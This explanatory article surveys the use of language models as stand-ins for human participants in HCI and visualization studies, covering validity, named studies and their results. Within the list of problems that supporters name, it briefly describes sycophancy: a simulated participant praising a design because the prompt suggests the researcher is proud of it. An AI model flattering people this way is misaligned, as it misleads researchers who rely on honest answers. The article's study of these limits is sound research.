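# Language models as substitutes for human participants in HCI and visualization studies

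## What does it mean to use a language model as a study participant?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. Data visualization studies how charts and maps convey data. Both fields rely on user studies, in which people use or judge a design and researchers record their performance, opinions or behavior. In the early 2020s, some researchers began to give the same instructions and tasks to large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge collections of text to produce plausible continuations of the text they receive. A model is called a simulated participant when researchers treat its answers like a person's. Other writers use the terms synthetic participant, synthetic user or, for a whole group, silicon sample.

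### What user studies measure

In a typical visualization study, a participant looks at a chart and answers a question about it. The researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it took. They may also ask for a rating or a choice between designs. Some interview participants afterwards or have them think aloud. Many ratings come from standard questionnaires. With the NASA Task Load Index, for example, people rate a task they have just finished from 0 to 100 on mental demand, frustration and four other aspects of workload. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a tenth of the papers at CHI 2024, the main HCI conference, used it.

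A language model can supply most of these measures, but they don't always mean the same thing as they do for people. Its response time depends on the hardware and the length of the output, so it is a poor measure of how hard a chart is to read. A model's rating is a number that fits the prompt rather than a report of an experience, as a person's rating would be.

Most visualization studies now run online, according to *ReVISit 2* (Cutler, Wilburn and colleagues, 2025). Participants usually sign up on a crowdsourcing platform, such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, and take short studies for pay. Kuo's team, for instance, recruited through Prolific, paid each person $10 plus a possible $5 bonus, and kept 162 participants after discarding 26 careless submissions. Before the main study, researchers normally run a pilot, a small trial with colleagues or a few early recruits. The pilot exposes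 confusing questions and faulty recording, and its data help researchers estimate how many participants the main study needs.

### Earlier stand-ins for users

HCI researchers calculated what users would do long before they had language models. In the early 1980s, Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell developed GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules). An analyst breaks a task into elementary operations, such as a keystroke or a pointing movement, and adds up the time each one takes. *Model-based Task Analysis and Large-scale Video-based Remote Evaluation Methods* (2021) recommends such models as a cheap evaluation before an experiment with people. The simplest version covers only an expert performing a routine task without errors, so it misses most of the problems a newcomer would have.

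Later models covered more mental processes. ACT-R added memory, attention and learning, according to *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026). *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (2023) describes an approach in which a program learns, usually by trial and error, the best way to act within human limits. All these models make explicit assumptions about people. If a predicted time is wrong, someone can find the step responsible and correct it, whereas a language model has no explicit set of steps to check.

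The idea of using a language model as a respondent came largely from survey research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short first-person backstories containing demographic facts and had it answer as the person described might. Because a model's training text represents some groups far more than others, they drew the backstories in the proportions of the real population. They called this method silicon sampling. It requires what they called algorithmic fidelity, which means that the model must reproduce the different patterns of attitudes found in different groups, not just the attitudes of a plausible average American. HCI researchers soon tried something similar. In 2023, for example, Hämäläinen and colleagues had GPT-3 answer open-ended questions about video games as art.

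### One simulated study, step by step

Suppose a transit agency wants to publish monthly passenger numbers for four bus routes. Design A puts four lines in one chart, and design B gives each route its own small chart. The agency's researchers want to know which design riders read more accurately and find easier, so they plan to ask "Which route lost the most passengers between March and September?" and "How easy was this chart to read, from 1 to 7?" In a between-subjects study with people, they would show design A to 60 riders and design B to another 60. In a within-subjects study, every rider would see both designs.

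To simulate a study that compares two chart designs showing the same passenger numbers, researchers first choose a model. It should be multimodal, meaning that it accepts images as well as text, because if they pasted the numbers into the prompt instead, the model would receive the same input for both designs. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. When it is near zero, repeated runs give almost the same answer.

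The next step is to write a persona, which describes the person the model will play, such as "You are a 34-year-old nurse who takes the bus to work and seldom reads charts." The researchers might write 60 of these to mirror the agency's riders. Other researchers use no persona, or a long life story, or a real person's earlier survey answers and interview transcripts. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this last kind a "digital twin" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.

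The model then receives the instructions and the chart, in a form as close as possible to what people would get. Small decisions at this step can change the result. In *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?*, Shao, Shan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4V could give different charts identical ratings when shown one per session, but clearly different ratings when shown three together. They therefore turned between-subjects comparisons into within-subjects ones. This produced usable ratings but also changed the task, because a side-by-side comparison draws attention to differences that someone who saw only one chart might never notice.

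The researchers now collect 600 answers, five from each of 60 personas for each of two designs. This is not equivalent to surveying 600 riders. The repetitions measure how much the model's output varies by chance, and adding more of them brings no new information about people. Some answers will be refusals or in the wrong format, and the researchers need a rule for handling those. They also have to decide whether to ask for a number. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from marketing in which the model writes a free-text reaction instead, and software converts the text into ratings based on its similarity to reference statements.

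Finally, researchers analyze the answers as they would a person's: percentage correct, average rating, difference between designs, statistical test. The data look like those from a human study and don't show how much the results depended on the earlier choices. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tried 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning setting, demographic detail and way of presenting the questions. The simulated participants answered two psychological questionnaires that 85 people had also completed. The people's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26, while the simulated participants' correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the combination. The most accurate combination gave 0.24, but raising only its temperature changed this to −0.18. Some of the variation is expected with only 85 people, whose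 own data also gave quite different correlations when Cummins split them in half. Still, a team without human data could not have known which combination to trust.

### Four uses that need different evidence

Arguments about simulated participants often go wrong because the two sides have different uses in mind. The most ambitious use is replacement, where the agency publishes design B because simulated riders read it better, without showing either chart to a real rider. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) defines a "substitution proposal" as one in which the model simulates participants' thinking, decisions and attitudes to fill their role in a project. Researchers who defend replacement usually compare the model with people in one setting, then rely on the agreement carrying over to a related setting where they have no human answers.

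A model can be less accurate when it is used only to pilot a study, because people still take part afterwards. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gives a draft study to 50 personas and searches the reasoning that the model writes before each answer. One draft question asked how often people had come across AI-generated content. Some personas reasoned that they were bad at spotting it and answered "Rarely"; others reasoned that they were good at it and answered "Often". The question therefore mixed up exposure to AI-generated content with the ability to detect it. Hazra and colleagues argue that a question open to incompatible readings is defective whoever produces the readings, so the personas need not be accurate. This seems right for the flaws that a simulated pilot finds, but the pilot can miss others, so finding none is weak evidence that people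 will understand the questions. The argument does not apply when a pilot is used to choose the better design or set the number of participants, because those decisions depend on accurate answers.

A team can also add simulated answers to human ones. The agency might recruit 40 riders, simulate 1,000, and use the cases where it has both kinds of answer to correct the remaining simulated answers. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration, and it depends on assumptions discussed in a later section.

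The agency could also ask the model what is wrong with design A. This would be expert criticism, similar to a heuristic evaluation, in which a usability specialist checks a design against a list of principles. Such criticism is useful if the faults are real, whether or not a typical rider would have mentioned them. Knowing far more about charts than any rider may therefore make a model a better critic, but the same knowledge is a defect in a simulated participant. Researchers do not always distinguish between these two uses. Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, found models serving as "participants & users" in 11 of 153 CHI papers on language models from 2020 to 2024, and one of those 11 papers used a model to automate heuristic evaluation.

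### What a match can mean

A claim that a model "matched" people may refer to the average answer, the spread of answers, or the effect of a design change. A model can match people on one of these and fail completely on the others. Some invented ease ratings for the two bus charts, with 60 answers per design, illustrate this. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average.

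| | Average, design A | Average, design B | Effect (B − A) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Model X | 4.8 | 4.7 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Model Y | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 | 0.4 |

Model X's estimates are within 0.3 of a point for both designs, but they put the designs in the wrong order. Model Y gets the effect exactly right, even though both of its estimates are 1.5 points too high. The error in the effect equals the error for B minus the error for A, so a constant error cancels out, while small unequal errors can reverse a small effect.

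Model Y's answers vary too little. Among riders, a half-point difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In Model Y's answers, the same difference is almost seven times its standard error and looks beyond doubt. If the agency used Model Y's answers to plan its study, it would conclude that it needed about a dozen riders per design for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, when it would actually need about 140.

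In real studies too, a model can match people's average rating and still disagree with them about which design is harder. Kuo and colleagues had people and a Gemini model shop on a mock website and rate their workload out of 600. For the plain version, people averaged 122 and the model averaged 119, in the setup that tracked people best overall. The researchers then made one version harder by complicating the purchasing rules, and another by hiding item names and moving the explanation of sizes to a separate guide. People rated the poor layout harder than the complicated rules (201 against 158), while the model rated the rules harder (185 against 150).

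In *Write, Rank, or Rate* (2025), people and GPT-4o ranked three kinds of chart. Both tended to prefer line charts, but GPT-4o varied less in where it placed heatmaps, which show values as colors. People placed heatmaps first or second in 24% of their rankings, while GPT-4o did so only seven times.

### Internal and external validity

A study can find the correct effect for the wrong reason. Its internal validity is the degree to which it shows that only the tested change caused the difference. To establish this with people, researchers randomly assign participants to designs so that the groups are alike on average. A simulated study seems to do better, because the same persona can see each design with no memory of the other.

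*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why using a language model as a study participant can mislead. A short persona leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the design under test. In the paper's example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may drift into playing a serious athlete if the coach uses technical terms, or someone less active if the coach keeps to generalities. If *L* is the stated persona, *X* the unstated traits and *A* the condition (0 or 1), random assignment makes P(*X* | *A* = 1, *L*) equal to P(*X* | *A* = 0, *L*). Nothing in a simulated study guarantees this, so a difference in satisfaction may reflect a difference between the simulated men rather than between the coaches. To detect the drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated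 user about something the condition could not have changed, such as race, and compare the answers across conditions. They found evidence of drift in several major model families.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people and settings. Even without drift, a simulated study would show only how one model responds to two charts. Applying the result to bus riders requires evidence about bus riders, and testing more models does not provide that evidence. When Kuo and colleagues repeated an email-writing task with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both ranked the two harder versions in the same order as Gemini had, whereas people had leaned slightly the other way.

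## Why do some researchers want models to stand in for people?

User studies are slow, and some are expensive. SimUser's developers, whose tool simulates people using mobile apps, tested two versions of a smartwatch app on 48 people. The 45-minute sessions took 36 hours in total, and the team then had to transcribe and categorize everything participants said. Online chart studies are cheaper. Kuo's team paid its 162 participants at least $1,620 in total, which is small next to the researchers' salaries. Saving money is therefore a better reason to simulate long, supervised sessions than short online ones, except for researchers who have almost no budget. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) mention students and researchers in low-income countries, who may have to choose between a simulated study and none.

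Designers who lack time can face the same choice. SimUser's developers interviewed ten designers and evaluators, who said it was hard to involve users while a design was still changing. Designers often relied on their own guesses instead. A simulated user could be much less accurate than a real one and still improve on those guesses. This supports using a model as a critic or in a pilot, because the team can still test the finished design on people.

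A team may also have more designs than it can test. Suppose the transit agency has three layouts, four color schemes and two ways of labeling the lines. That makes 24 charts, and showing each to 60 different people would take 1,440 riders. The agency could have a model rank all 24, then show riders only the best three. *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that sends simulated users through surveys, chatbots and websites, and stresses that the software can repeat the runs and do many at once. The model's ranking needs to be accurate in this kind of pilot, because riders never see a good design that the model ranks low.

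Researchers might also use cheap model answers to supplement a small human sample. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) show in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* that adding model predictions to an experiment's human data can, under some conditions, make the experiment's estimates more precise. Their software helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

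### People and conditions that are hard to study

Some people seldom take part in design research. *Simulating the Human in HCD with ChatGPT* (Schmidt, Elagroudy and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of travelers too busy for a focus group about a first-class cabin and immigrants without legal status who would not feel safe at a university. (HCD, or human-centered design, involves users throughout a project.) The researchers argue that such people have often described their experiences in online forums, and that a model trained on those forums can convey some of what they wrote.

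This is an argument for replacement, since the people being simulated will not be there to correct the model. Their absence also makes the model's answers hard to check. The model may have little of their writing to learn from, too, because someone who avoids a university for fear of deportation may avoid public forums for the same reason. The argument works better when the model is used to criticize a design. For example, Schmidt and colleagues suggest simulating users with color vision deficiencies. If a simulated rider complains that the red and green lines look alike, the agency can check the colors without trusting the model's account of color blindness.

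Other studies could burden or harm their participants. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* cites social media platform testing as a case where experiments on real users would be impractical or unethical. A researcher might want to know whether a feed that promotes angry posts makes its readers more hostile. A simulated pilot could identify the versions of the feed most likely to do harm, so that researchers don't have to show them to anyone. If every version is unacceptable to test on people, the simulation has to replace the human study, and there are no human results to compare it with. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing separate components of the simulation in smaller human studies as a partial remedy when the full experiment is impossible with people.

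Supporters also point out that human data have faults. Participants on crowdsourcing platforms earn more per hour if they hurry, and some answer carelessly. Schmidt and colleagues note that researchers often question the validity of surveys run on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, so a simulated survey should be judged against those surveys as they are. That is fair, but researchers can remove many careless participants by checking reading speeds and written answers, and those who remain mostly add noise. A model's errors, by contrast, may all go in the same direction, and a larger sample does not reduce them. Poor human data are also an unreliable standard for judging a model. The argument does support adding simulated answers to human ones as a check and looking more closely at both when they disagree.

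### An early test with video games

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic HCI Research Data* (2023) remains a useful test of these hopes because it examines the same kind of answer in several ways. Hämäläinen, Tavast and Kunnari took their questions from an existing online questionnaire, which asked people to describe, in at least 50 words, a time when they had experienced a digital game as art. They put this question to GPT-3 as part of a written interview and let the model continue the text. The 178 human answers appeared only after the training cutoff of the main GPT-3 versions, so those versions could not have memorized them.

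In the first experiment, 155 people each read ten human answers and ten generated by GPT-3, in random order, and guessed whether a person had written each one. They judged 54.5% of the human answers to be human, and 59.5% of GPT-3's. The researchers had expected the opposite. When the judges explained what made an answer seem human, more than half mentioned emotions or feelings, which GPT-3 described at length. The generated answers averaged 142 words, against 81 for the human ones, and the extra length may also have made them seem more human.

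Answers that sounded human were not always correct. The researchers read 200 more generated answers and found that many did not answer the question, rambled or stopped partway. On average they accepted 64% of the answers to the basic prompt, and 79% when the prompt supplied the opening words "I'm thinking of the game". One fluent answer described looking after a baby in *Journey*, which has no baby, an error that only a reader who knew the game would have noticed.

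The researchers then compared the content of the two sets of answers. In both, story and music were the most common reasons for calling a game art, but the games named were very different. The largest of the original GPT-3 models named only 17.3% of the games that people had named. A newer version, which OpenAI had tuned on user feedback, wrote more polished answers but named *Journey* in 151 of 178 interviews, whereas people mentioned it seven times. GPT-3 would therefore have given a researcher a reasonable list of reasons why games can feel like art, but a badly misleading picture of which games people experience that way.

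Hämäläinen and colleagues recommended generated answers for exploring ideas, drafting interview questions and trying out analysis software before real data arrive. They wanted researchers to confirm any finding with real people, and warned that the same technique could help people fake answers on crowdsourcing platforms. In Aalto University's *Chat AIs can role play humans in surveys and pilot studies*, Hämäläinen said that language models "cannot and should not replace real participants".

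### Simulated users of apps and websites

Answering a question about a past experience takes only text, but a usability test also requires an interface. SimUser therefore uses two copies of GPT-4. One represents the app and describes each screen from its code and images. The other plays the user, stating what it expects to see next, looking for something to press, and commenting on any difference between what it expected and what the screen shows. The developers had tried using a single copy, but it confused the two roles.

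The researchers compared SimUser with the 48 smartwatch testers, half of them university students and half older adults with an average age of 61. They ran SimUser ten times for each group with each of the two versions, 40 times in total. It reproduced between 73% and 88% of the situations and related needs people had mentioned, such as running in a park or wanting to listen to music. It also matched 80% of the 2,875 remarks and actions the researchers had coded from the human sessions.

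The 80% figure overstates how well SimUser matched the feedback on usability. Nearly half of those 2,875 items record how people looked at the screen or what they pressed, such as holding down a red button to end a run, and SimUser matched 93% of these. It matched 68% of the items about the app's usability. That share was 79% for the older adults and only 58% for the students, who asked for things like custom gestures and compared the app with others they had used. SimUser had also received background information about these same testers, so the trial does not show how well it would do for users nobody had recruited.

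Counting matches also leaves out false alarms. About 45% of SimUser's feedback matched nothing that people had said. Some of it was valuable, such as a request for emergency help from a simulated user with high blood pressure. The feedback also repeatedly included requests for sounds and vibrations, although nearly half of the real users said they could do without them. A designer can discard the bad suggestions, so SimUser is useful as a critic, but its output doesn't show how many users would have a given problem. SimUser's developers likewise present it as a source of ideas, not a replacement for tests with people.

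In *UXAgent*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a narrower goal of testing the study itself before any participant arrives. Their system generates thousands of personas and has a model use a real website as each one. It records their actions and makes videos of the sessions, and the researcher can interview a simulated user afterwards. If most simulated users abandon a shopping task at the same step, the researcher can check whether the website or the task instructions caused the problem. Five user experience researchers who evaluated the system praised the idea but worried about how such agents would affect their field. Their opinions suggest that researchers might want the tool, but are not evidence that the simulated users behave like real shoppers.

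Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues tried replacement more directly in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*. They used seven language models in place of the participants to repeat a user study that had compared two ways of explaining an AI system's decision. A causal explanation gives the reason for the decision ("Your loan was refused because your income is low"), while a counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed it ("With $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan"). The models reproduced most of the original conclusions. How closely they agreed with people depended on the model, on whether it had its earlier answers in memory and on how much its output varied. Cummins found the same sensitivity in psychological questionnaires.

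### Predicting the results of experiments

The most impressive evidence for simulation comes from social science. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, different groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the messages and questions, described imaginary respondents, and asked how they would answer. They then calculated each predicted effect by subtracting one group's average simulated answer from another's. Across 476 effects, measured on 105,165 people, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85.

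The study has since appeared in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so memorized results cannot explain it. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, though still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. In the published version, the model also systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, says the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

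A high correlation and wrong effect sizes are compatible because correlation ignores scale. It is defined as

*r* = cov(*x*, *y*) / (*s*ₓ *s*ᵧ),

where *x* is the predicted effect, *y* is the actual effect, cov is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together), and *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are their standard deviations. Doubling every prediction doubles both cov(*x*, *y*) and *s*ₓ, so *r* stays the same. Suppose three changes to a chart raise the share of correct answers by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every prediction is twice too large. Adding a constant makes no difference to *r* either. If the true effects were −1, 0 and 1, predictions of 1, 2 and 3 would also correlate perfectly, although the model would be recommending a change that does harm.

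The error in effect size matters when researchers use a pilot to set the number of participants. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an estimate that is double the true effect leads to a study with a quarter of the people it needs. A team aiming for an 80% chance of detecting the effect would have a chance of about 29%. Researchers could halve the predictions to compensate, but only if they had reason to think that the model exaggerates as much in their field as it did in American survey experiments.

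Choosing between designs requires only the right order, and the result is more encouraging for that purpose. If the effects roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.85 means the model orders about 82% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. However, a random pair from the collection may come from two unrelated experiments, one with a large effect and one with almost none. The effects of two versions of the same bus chart would usually differ much less, so the model would order them incorrectly more often.

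Laypeople also did well at this task. Their forecasts in the earlier version correlated with the results at 0.84 after a correction for measurement error, against 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Anthis and colleagues. Many of the effects must have been fairly easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt's team did not report how GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, where researchers would learn the most from a simulation. Bickley notes that the *Nature* study got its best predictions by combining the model's forecasts with people's, which favors adding the model to human judgment.

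Models seem to have more trouble reproducing effects that differ between groups or situations. *The AI interviewer* summarizes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. HCI researchers often care about such interactions, for example whether small separate charts help inexperienced readers more than experienced ones.

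### What supporters recommend

Anthis and colleagues are among the strongest advocates of simulation. They think researchers can use models now for pilots and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. Beyond that, they see possible uses in repeating human studies and in checking whether a result depends on the researchers' choices of method. They do not claim that models can already replace participants in general. They treat complete studies without people as a longer-term aim and name five problems to solve on the way.

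One problem is a lack of diversity, since models give answers that are too alike. In one game, players pick a number from 11 to 20 and win that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. The median human choice is 17, while models almost always pick 19 or 20. Anthis and colleagues define bias as systematic errors about particular groups, and they point out that removing a stereotype can make a simulation less accurate. For example, a model that assumes half of chief executives are women would misdescribe the Fortune 500, where about 90% are men. Sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user, comes from training models to be helpful assistants. A sycophantic simulated participant might praise a design because the prompt suggests that the researcher is proud of it.

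The remaining two problems, alienness and generalization, are more fundamental. Alienness means that a model can produce humanlike results by an unhumanlike process. In personality tests, for instance, models reproduced the broad patterns but failed on individual questions. Generalization means staying accurate in situations that existing data do not cover. This matters a great deal for design research because new interfaces are often meant to let people do something they have not done before.

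Anthis and colleagues consider all five challenges "tractable." They suggest giving the model long interviews with real people instead of a line of demographic facts, or asking it to predict people's answers as an expert would instead of playing a participant. They also recommend further training on human data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this with 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The best resulting model's predictions aligned 36% better with human answers in studies it had not seen. Anthis and colleagues also want researchers to publish simulated predictions before collecting human data, alongside forecasts by human experts, so that failures become as visible as successes. They treat the promise of simulation as an empirical question, but some of Agnew and colleagues' objections to replacing participants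 would remain even if the models were accurate.

Schmidt and colleagues expect models to supplement user studies rather than replace them, and they favor combining small studies of real people with large simulations. But they also write that involving users "is not an end in itself", and argue that designers should not take up people's time if a model can provide information of the same quality. Taken literally, this rule permits replacement, but someone has to compare the model with real users to know whether the quality is the same. A company that tests similar checkout pages every month could make that comparison regularly and learn where its model fails, but a researcher with an unfamiliar kind of chart would have no such record to rely on.

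Schmidt and colleagues' other main demand is openness, so that a customer or reader can tell whether a list of requirements came from a focus group or from ChatGPT. They expect this to matter more as simulation spreads, because cheaper methods put pressure on competitors and may make it hard for designers who want to keep working only with people.

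## Do models judge charts as people do?

A transit agency that shows riders a chart can check their answers against its data when it asks which bus route lost the most passengers, but not when it asks whether the chart is easy to read, whether it looks good or what message it conveys. For those questions, the riders' own judgments are the only standard, and riders often disagree. Researchers can test a simulated study of such questions only by comparing it with a human one, so several teams have repeated finished human studies with a model.

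Shao and colleagues repeated six published experiments in which people had rated charts, mostly using GPT-4V, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. They gave the model the original instructions and charts, usually told it to answer as an average user, and checked whether its ratings supported the 17 conclusions drawn from the human ratings. They compared conclusions rather than raw scores because the model used rating scales differently. For example, when people rated how well a set of dots fitted a line from 0 to 100, most of their ratings were between 45 and 90, while GPT-4V's were between 70 and 85.

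### Ratings of ease and beauty

One of the experiments compared line charts, heatmaps and icicle plots as ways of showing values over time. An icicle plot shows amounts as blocks, with the block for each week above the blocks for its days. People gave icicle plots low ratings for finding a high point, a low point or a trend, but high ratings for comparing totals. GPT-4V gave them low ratings for every task.

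The mistake appeared in the model's written reasoning, which described adding up the daily blocks even though a reader could simply compare the weekly ones. When Shao and colleagues inserted a hint about the larger blocks, GPT-4V gave the icicle plot its highest confidence rating. But they knew which hint to give because they already had the human result. They also tried an automatic version, in which another model searched the web for facts about icicle plots and added the relevant ones to the prompt. The icicle plot then came first in about a fifth of the runs, up from none, but this was still far from people's clear preference for it.

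Models have more trouble judging beauty. In a study of black-and-white fill patterns, people found geometric patterns in bar charts less attractive than patterns made of small icons, but GPT-4V rated the icons lowest. Shao and colleagues found that the model gave nearly the same score to all five of the questionnaire's items about beauty. Newer models also agree only weakly with people. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) compared 12 models, including GPT-5, with human experts and found correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 on three aspects of aesthetics. A correlation of 0.4 means that one set of scores accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the other. The models did better at judging whether a chart represented its data faithfully, which is closer to a question with a correct answer. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) simulated ratings that included beauty by using personas with different levels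 of visualization literacy, which a later section discusses.

### Matching what experts already expect

To learn when a model's ratings could be trusted, Shao and colleagues described each experiment to five visualization researchers who had not read the papers, and asked them to predict the result and say how confident they were. The experts' confidence was high for five of the 17 conclusions, and GPT-4V's ratings supported three of those: icicle plots are harder to use for most tasks, widely scattered dots look like a worse fit, and horizontal timelines are the easiest to read. Of the other 12 conclusions, the ratings fully supported one and partly supported four.

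The pattern is plausible, but 17 cases are too few to establish it. If the experts' confidence had nothing to do with the model's success, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 5% of the time. Conclusions from the same experiment are also not independent of each other.

If models are least reliable when experts are unsure how a user study will turn out, that severely limits what researchers can discover with them. Researchers run user studies mainly because they don't know the outcome, so a human study is most valuable in those same cases. When experts can predict the outcome confidently, researchers could ask an expert and skip both the participants and the model.

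A model can also repeat the experts' mistakes. In one of the original studies, viewers asked to estimate an average from a scatterplot with missing data were most confident when the chart left the missing points out. The researchers had expected confidence to be highest when the chart filled the gaps with average estimates. The estimated chance that a viewer would rate their confidence at 3 or higher out of 5 was 64% for the chart with points left out and 52% for the chart with average estimates. GPT-4V reversed the order, with 48% of its ratings at 3 or higher for the first chart and 57% for the second. A study that used GPT-4V in place of people would therefore have confirmed the researchers' hypothesis.

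The original researchers had predicted that people would prefer circular and spiral timelines for recurring events, such as a weekly routine, but people showed no clear preference for them. GPT-4V normally chose the horizontal timeline 97% of the time and never chose a circle or spiral. But when Shao and colleagues explicitly asked it to compare different types of events, it recommended circles and spirals for recurring ones, with or without the images. The wording of the question had apparently prompted the model to repeat a textbook claim about timelines.

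Outside the high-confidence cases, GPT-4V fully matched only one human result, which had surprised people. Viewers lowered their ratings of a line's fit by up to 36 points out of 100 when the dots scattered more widely around it, but by only about 8 points when the dots sat mostly on one side. GPT-4V also reacted much more to scatter than to one-sidedness. However, it was less sensitive to one-sidedness than people were, so it may have matched the result because it hardly detected it.

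Shao and colleagues then repeated this experiment with the dots almost entirely one-sided, collecting new ratings from 37 people and having GPT-4V rate the same kinds of chart. People and model put the charts in the same order. The researchers suggest that once a model has matched a study, a team could use it to try out new settings for the next version. That may be useful, but in this case the more extreme setting had not changed the order, so assuming that the old result would still hold would have been just as accurate as using GPT-4V.

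### What the ratings respond to

Useful simulated participants should react to the chart, and their reactions should differ from one another. Shao and colleagues wrote 24 user profiles based on the people in the time-series study, varying gender, age, education and background. The profiles barely changed GPT-4V's ratings, and raising the model's temperature did not reproduce the differences between real people. The researchers concluded that GPT-4V could at best imitate an average user.

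They also converted the charts to grayscale. The scores stayed similar, and the model's explanations didn't mention the gray or the missing color. Similar scores alone would not show a problem, since people can read a well-made heatmap in shades of gray. But a heatmap shows its values through color, so a participant who never mentions color may be rating heatmaps in general rather than the one in the image.

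The set of charts the model saw together strongly affected its responses, though it should have mattered less. The model responded differently to single and side-by-side charts, as described earlier, and its standard seemed to shift from one set of images to another in the experiment with dots and lines. People can show such effects too, but an agency that compares a model's ratings from separate sessions may be measuring which charts each session included.

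Text in an image could also outweigh the visual impression. People tend to judge a value as larger when the axis limits place it near the top of the chart. GPT-4V's ratings contradicted this finding, which the researchers attributed to the model's focus on the axis labels. This is one of the two conclusions that the experts were confident about and the model got wrong.

*Leveraging LLMs to Infer Causality from Visualized Data* (Wang, Borland and Gotz, 2024) separated the influence of a chart on causal judgments from that of prior belief. GPT-4 rated 56 pairs of concepts that people had already rated, answering questions of the form "How much will an increase in X cause an increase in Y?" on a scale from 1 to 5. It answered first without a chart, and then with a line chart, bar chart or scatterplot that showed either no relationship or a strong upward one. The researchers told it to rely on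 the general public's knowledge, asked each question 50 times and averaged the answers.

Without charts, GPT-4 agreed with people when their average rating was below about 2 or above about 4, but diverged on the pairs in between. As in the result with the visualization experts, the model did best where the answer was most obvious.

When shown a chart, people moved their ratings toward what it showed, while GPT-4's ratings changed less. A chart with no relationship lowered some of GPT-4's ratings for the uncertain pairs, but a strong upward trend had no obvious effect on any pair. As a simulated participant, GPT-4 therefore did not reproduce what such a study measures, which is how much a chart changes people's minds. Its smaller changes are arguably defensible, because a trend in a chart does not prove that one thing causes the other. GPT-4 was the only model in this comparison, and the researchers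 describe their work as preliminary.

### Remembered results

All the published experiments that Shao and colleagues repeated were older than GPT-4V's latest training data, so the model may have been trained on the papers, including their results. The researchers call this data pollution, and a test on the missing-data study suggests that it is a real concern.

In that test they removed the images. When they kept the original instructions, which mentioned groups of colored dots that the model could no longer see, the ratings were badly wrong. They then replaced the details with a general description of the task and the ways of handling missing data. GPT-4V gave an average confidence of 3.85 to the chart that left missing points out and 3.6 to the chart with average estimates. People had rated the charts in the same order, but the model had reversed it when it could see the charts. It also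 wrote that users might be overconfident in the chart that left points out, much as the original paper had argued.

The model thus came closer to the published finding when it had less information about the experiment, probably because the general wording led it to recall the paper or a discussion of it. The evidence is indirect. It comes from a single finding with a gap of only a quarter of a point, and the model might have reasoned its way to the same answer. The difference matters to anyone who wants to predict a new result with a simulated study, because only reasoning could work on a chart nobody has studied.

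In any test based on published studies, a model may match the human result because it memorized it, so the match rate could overstate how well the model would predict a new study. A mismatch is harder to attribute to memory, since a model that had memorized the result and could use it would have given it. Memory could also help explain the link with expert confidence, because experts tend to be confident about findings that papers and textbooks repeat, and those findings also appear often in a model's training text.

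A model cannot have trained on human data that appeared after its training ended, such as the data in Hämäläinen's study of games. Shao's team also collected new ratings for its experiment with one-sided dots. An easier check is to remove the chart. If the model gives the same ratings without it, they cannot be evidence about how the chart looks.

### What viewers take away from a chart

Ratings limit participants to a few numbers, but designers often care more about the message viewers take from a chart, which can change with the design even when the data stay the same. In *Write, Rank, or Rate*, Stokes, Lin and Bearfield asked people and GPT-4o for their takeaways from line charts, dot plots and heatmaps of data over time. They sorted the takeaways into five kinds: large trends, small trends, overall shapes, individual points and clusters of similar values.

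About 97% of the people's takeaways were accurate, compared with 63% of GPT-4o's. A fifth of the model's takeaways contained a wrong value. GPT-4o also commonly described trends that were not there, doing so 83 times, always with heatmaps. These errors matter here because a takeaway from a misread chart is weak evidence of what the design leads viewers to notice.

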